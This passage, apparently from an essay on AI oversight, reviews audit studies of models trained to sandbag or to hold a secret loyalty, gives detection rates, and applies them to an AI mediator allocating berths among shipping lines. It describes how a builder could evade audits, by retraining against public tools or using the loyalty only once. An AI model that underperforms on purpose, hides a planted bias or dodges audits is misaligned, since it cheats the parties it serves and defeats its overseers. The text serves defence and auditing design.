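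Later audits have been less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained some models to deliberately underperform on tests, and gave harmless ones odd habits as a distraction. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of behaviour in 56 models and had an AI agent investigate them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician in certain conversations.

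| Study | What the auditors could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Examine the weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams succeeded |
| Marks and colleagues | Send messages only | 1 team failed |
| Taylor and colleagues | Send messages and look inside the models | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | Also train the models | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |
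| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat only | Correct in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat plus the best extra tool | Correct in 58.0% of runs |
| Lamerton and Roger | Send prompts, without knowing whom the model favoured | 0% detection |
| Lamerton and Roger | Send prompts, knowing whom it favoured | 0% to 17%, depending on model and method |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. In *AuditBench*, for instance, the agent could make ten guesses per run, and one correct guess counted as success.

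Access to a model's insides helped less than the first study suggested. In the best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tried, a second AI model wrote the beginnings of many different texts, and the suspect model continued them outside the usual chat format. This doesn't require looking inside the model, but makers of closed models often don't allow it. Taylor and colleagues report that auditors who could see inside the models missed one of the two deliberately weak ones and wrongly accused all three harmless ones.

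Training data may be a better place to look. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor read 100 conversations from each set of training data. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven that the monitor rated most suspicious were planted. When about one in 32 was planted, one of the three rated most suspicious was. These numbers are small, and a careful attacker could write training data that looks harmless. Still, the results suggest that the lines should ask for a model's training data as well as its weights, though most makers of open-weight models don't provide it.

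Auditors of a berth mediator would have the advantage of having only a few lines to check for favouritism. They could give the model the same dispute seven times, with the lines' names swapped, and see whether the deal changed. Lamerton and Roger made a similar comparison in which the auditors knew both the favoured politician and the conditions that triggered the favouritism. The model showed the favouritism in 18% of attempts with that politician's name and in 4% to 8% with other names. The lines might not guess the triggering conditions, in which case they would probably see a much smaller difference.

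A simpler method would be for the lines to replace their names with random labels in each dispute, so that the model isn't told whose offer it is reading. A model loyal to line one would then have to recognise it from details such as the size of its ships or the ports it uses. Hiding names works well for a short offer with a berth, a date and a price, but not for a long contract full of identifying details.

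### When real money is at stake

All these auditors looked for behaviour that researchers had planted. In real use nobody knows how many models have a secret loyalty, and if few do, most accusations will be false. Suppose one model in 100 has one, and an audit finds 58% of those but also accuses 10% of harmless models. In 10,000 audits, only 58 of about 1,050 accusations would be correct. The 10% is invented because *AuditBench* didn't measure false accusations, but the example shows why the lines shouldn't expel an operator because of one audit.

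A real attacker could also keep retraining its model against the audit tools, which are public, until they found nothing. Even the extra training that Sheshadri and colleagues used had a large effect. Averaged over their tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

Some parts of auditing would be easier outside the laboratory. The test models were much smaller than the best current ones, and stronger AI auditors may do better. The lines would also have years of real decisions to study. If line one ought to win half of a set of comparable disputes and a biased mediator raises its share to 60%, about 200 disputes would usually be enough to reveal the bias. If the mediator raises its share only to 55%, the lines would need about 800.

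A builder could avoid leaving such a pattern by using the loyalty only once, in the most valuable dispute of the year. To guard against that, the lines would need protections in place beforehand, such as hiding names from the models, using models from several makers, and having a person from each line read the deal before it becomes final.

None of these experiments put rival companies in charge of the instances with their own money at risk. The lines could run such an experiment as part of the hostility drill. They would trade a few cheap berths for real and pay a team to plant a bias in one line's model without telling the other lines which model it was. The team would win a prize if the bias got that line a berth, and the auditors would win it if they found the bias first.
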